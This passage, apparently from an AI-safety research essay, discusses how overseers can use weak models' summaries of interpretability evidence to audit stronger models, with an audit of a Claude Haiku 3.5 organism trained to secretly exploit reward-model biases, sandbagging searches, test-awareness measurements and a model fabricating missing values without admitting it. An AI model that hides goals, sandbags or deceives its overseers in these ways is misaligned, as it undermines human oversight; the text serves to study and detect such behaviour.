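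The target then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of direction had less effect. The edit described only a penalty for even numbers, so the target had to infer that it should favour odd ones. This is far better evidence for the claim about the reward than any number of matching passages. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

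A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The claim may be false, the researchers may have changed the wrong layer, or another part of the network may have compensated for the change. Reviewers should count a failure against the claim, but less heavily than they would count a success in its favour.

The same logic works when nobody knows the answer. No one can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, but overseers can change things that should affect that belief. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post about the same research, descriptions showed awareness of a test on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and on less than 1% of real conversations. The rate rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed the activations towards "being tested" and fell when they pushed the other way. Making eleven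 evaluations more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of the drops could be noise.

These results support comparisons, such as "more aware here than there", but not the percentages themselves. In a blackmail scenario, the autoencoder detected less awareness than the target openly expressed, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long. Overseers could run the same test on a weaker reader and check whether its reports move in the right directions.

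### Comparing independent summarizers

Weak models take little compute to run, so overseers can use several. If two of them reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, that conclusion is more likely to be right. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they learned from similar text, because they may share mistakes, as the explainers in *DECODE* could. Agreement between two different methods is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders generally supported the claims of natural language autoencoders, although the features were often too broad to confirm the details.

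Comparing summaries can also give a rough count of what both left out. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one summarizer reports n₁ dangerous features, another reports n₂, and m features are on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

If the lists have 12 and 10 features and share 4, the estimated total is 30. The two lists contain 18 different features, so about 12 are missing. The formula assumes that the summarizers miss features independently. If both lack the concept needed to recognize a certain danger, the features related to that danger will be on neither list and the estimate will be too low. Overseers should treat the estimate as a minimum and a small overlap as a warning.

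### What random checks can't rule out

A reviewer might inspect a random sample of the features that a summary left out. Suppose 300 turn out not to matter. If a share p of the omitted features did matter, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a reviewer inspects 300 randomly chosen features out of 10 million and finds none that are dangerous, up to about 1% of the features, or 100,000, could still be dangerous. This limit is roughly 3/n for a sample of n features, at 95% confidence. To lower it to 50 features, the reviewer would have to inspect about 600,000 and find nothing dangerous, which would take 10,000 hours at a minute each. These limits also assume that the reviewer would recognize every dangerous feature on sight.

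Random checks are good for estimating how often common errors occur, such as labels that are too vague. For rare dangers, reviewers need to search where the danger would appear. If they worry about sandbagging, they can run the target on tests it might fail on purpose and on similar tasks with nothing at stake, then list the features that are active only on the tests. If that leaves 500 features, one person can read them all in little more than a day. This search works only if someone has thought of sandbagging and the prompts bring it out.

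Overseers can use planted flaws to measure how often the summarizer reports a flaw that is definitely there, which neither kind of search can show. If it reports all 20 planted flaws, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%. With no false alarms, a clean summary would then lower a reviewer's suspicion of a flaw from 10% to about 1.5% at worst. Twenty planted flaws can therefore be more informative than hundreds of thousands of random checks, but only if the real flaw resembles the planted ones.

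### The audit of a model with a planted flaw

The most complete test of this kind is in the same Anthropic paper. The model organism was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploits the supposed biases of reward models. The invented documents list 52 such biases, and the model had learned to act on 47 of them. The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it lacked information about the earlier paper on this model organism. The agent had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour and list as many of the resulting habits as it could.

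Depending on the condition, the auditor could talk to the target, search its training data, and use a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. Both autoencoders were trained only on generic text. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report counted as a success if it established that the target knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing that the target put chocolate in recipes was not enough. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until Opus's grades matched theirs, then made no further changes.

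According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and then read the autoencoder's descriptions of the chocolate as an instance of known reward-model biases.

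The sparse autoencoder produced evidence of individual biases, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not of the concept that connected them. A summary based on its features could have described every habit correctly without telling the reviewer the cause. The natural language autoencoder helped auditors find the cause but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. Auditors who could search only the pretraining data got no benefit from it, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Auditors who could also search the later training data mostly looked there instead, and the natural language autoencoder raised their win rate.

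A win rate of 13% per run is a real improvement, but too low to justify relying on a single report. Ten independent runs would include at least one winning report about 75% of the time. But the grader had the right answer, and a reviewer without it would need the earlier checks to find the correct reports, probably only one or two of the ten.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not vary the auditor's strength, so their audit does not show how well a weaker auditor would do. The auditor, Sonnet 4.6, is newer and more capable than the target, Haiku 3.5. The autoencoder began as a copy of the target, and a model stronger than Sonnet 4.6 graded the results. A weaker auditor might not think to ask for a recipe, or might read twenty descriptions that refer to reward models and report only that they mention chocolate.

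#### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and found that training on one narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. An agent with access to these changes was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces, but sometimes also kept the model from learning the flaw properly.

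Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools succeed on planted flaws and fail on natural behaviour. A planted secret shows up as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. The causes of natural behaviour are usually in the prompt already. They add that Opus could guess each explanation in Anthropic's published case studies from a description of the behaviour alone. A test of summaries should therefore always include reviewers who don't see the internals.

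Overseers can also test summaries on flaws that nobody planted, as long as they already know what the summary should reveal. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks with some necessary information missing, and kept those in which it reliably made up the missing value without admitting it. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions from the point where the model did this contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the value as made up. Honest transcripts set off a false alarm about 1% of the time. Results varied too much between training runs to be useful for comparing versions of the autoencoder. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) builds stories and market scenes from templates, so that researchers can compute the true content of each activation without a judge.

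A reviewer has to repeat such tests whenever the reader changes. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every score improved early in training, but some later declined while reconstruction kept improving.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these tests measures whether a person with a weak model's summary makes better decisions. An experiment could measure this without being very large. Researchers would make several dozen versions of one open target model, most with one planted flaw and some with none. They would mix the flawed training data with ordinary text to avoid leaving obvious traces. Some flaws should be familiar, such as flattery, and a few should depend on concepts that small models lack.

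Summarizers of perhaps 1, 4, 14 and 70 billion parameters, from a model family unrelated to the target's, would then condense the same evidence to the same length. An AI auditor could first test every size to find where performance drops. Human reviewers would then be randomly assigned weak summaries, strong summaries, raw evidence with a search tool, or transcripts alone. Karvonen and colleagues' result makes the transcript-only group necessary.

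Researchers would score reviewers on the flaws they find, their false alarms on clean versions, and the time they take. All three matter, because a reviewer who flags every version will find every flaw, and one with unlimited time may not need a summary. Suppose reviewers find 60% of flaws with strong summaries and 45% with weak ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 170 reviews of flawed versions per group. If each reviewer did eight of these, each group would need about 22 reviewers, or 88 in all. In practice the experiment would need somewhat more, because one person's reviews tend to resemble each other.

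If summaries from weaker models did nearly as well as those from stronger ones, and both beat transcripts alone, the proposal would have passed its main test. If neither beat transcripts, the problem would be the evidence or the idea of summarizing it, and a stronger summarizer wouldn't help much. Perhaps the most likely result is that weaker models' summaries help with familiar flaws but not with others.

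No published human study seems to have done this. *DECODE* had three experts judge labels, but they weren't deciding anything about a model. A 2026 user study by Warren, Sun and colleagues, included as a chapter in Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), is closer in design. It examines how evidence and written explanations help people validate an AI's fact-checking verdicts. Claims about a model's internals are harder to check than factual verdicts, which people can compare with sources written for people. The thesis warns that a readable, persuasive explanation can misrepresent how a model reached its decision and give users unjustified confidence. Asking reviewers whether they found a summary helpful would therefore be a poor substitute for counting the flaws they found.

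### When to go beyond the summary

Until somebody runs that experiment, reviewers need rules for when a weak model's summary is not enough. When it isn't, a reviewer can read the raw evidence if they can understand it without help, or use a stronger model if they can't.

| Situation | What the reviewer should do | How the weak model's output still helps |
|---|---|---|
| One claim would change the decision | Read the passages behind it, then test it by intervention | Its links show where to look |
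| A label near a sensitive subject is true but vague | Read the passages, and ask a stronger model if they require expertise | It narrows the search to a few features |
| Two summarizers disagree | Examine the evidence on the disputed point | The disagreement supplies the question |
| The summary is clean, but the summarizer missed many planted flaws | Search for specific dangers, then get a stronger summary | Anything it did flag remains on the list |

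Using a stronger model reintroduces the risk that it will leave something out. To limit this, overseers should store the weak model's summary before the stronger model sees the evidence, and require the stronger model to account for every item the weak one flagged. The stronger model can then add findings but can't silently drop any of the weak model's. It could still explain them away, so overseers should ask it for explanations that people or ordinary programs can check.

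For example, a stronger model might explain that the gibberish in a weak model's label for Cammarata's "pr" neuron is encoded web addresses. The reviewer can check this without trusting the stronger model, because any free decoder will turn the addresses back into text.
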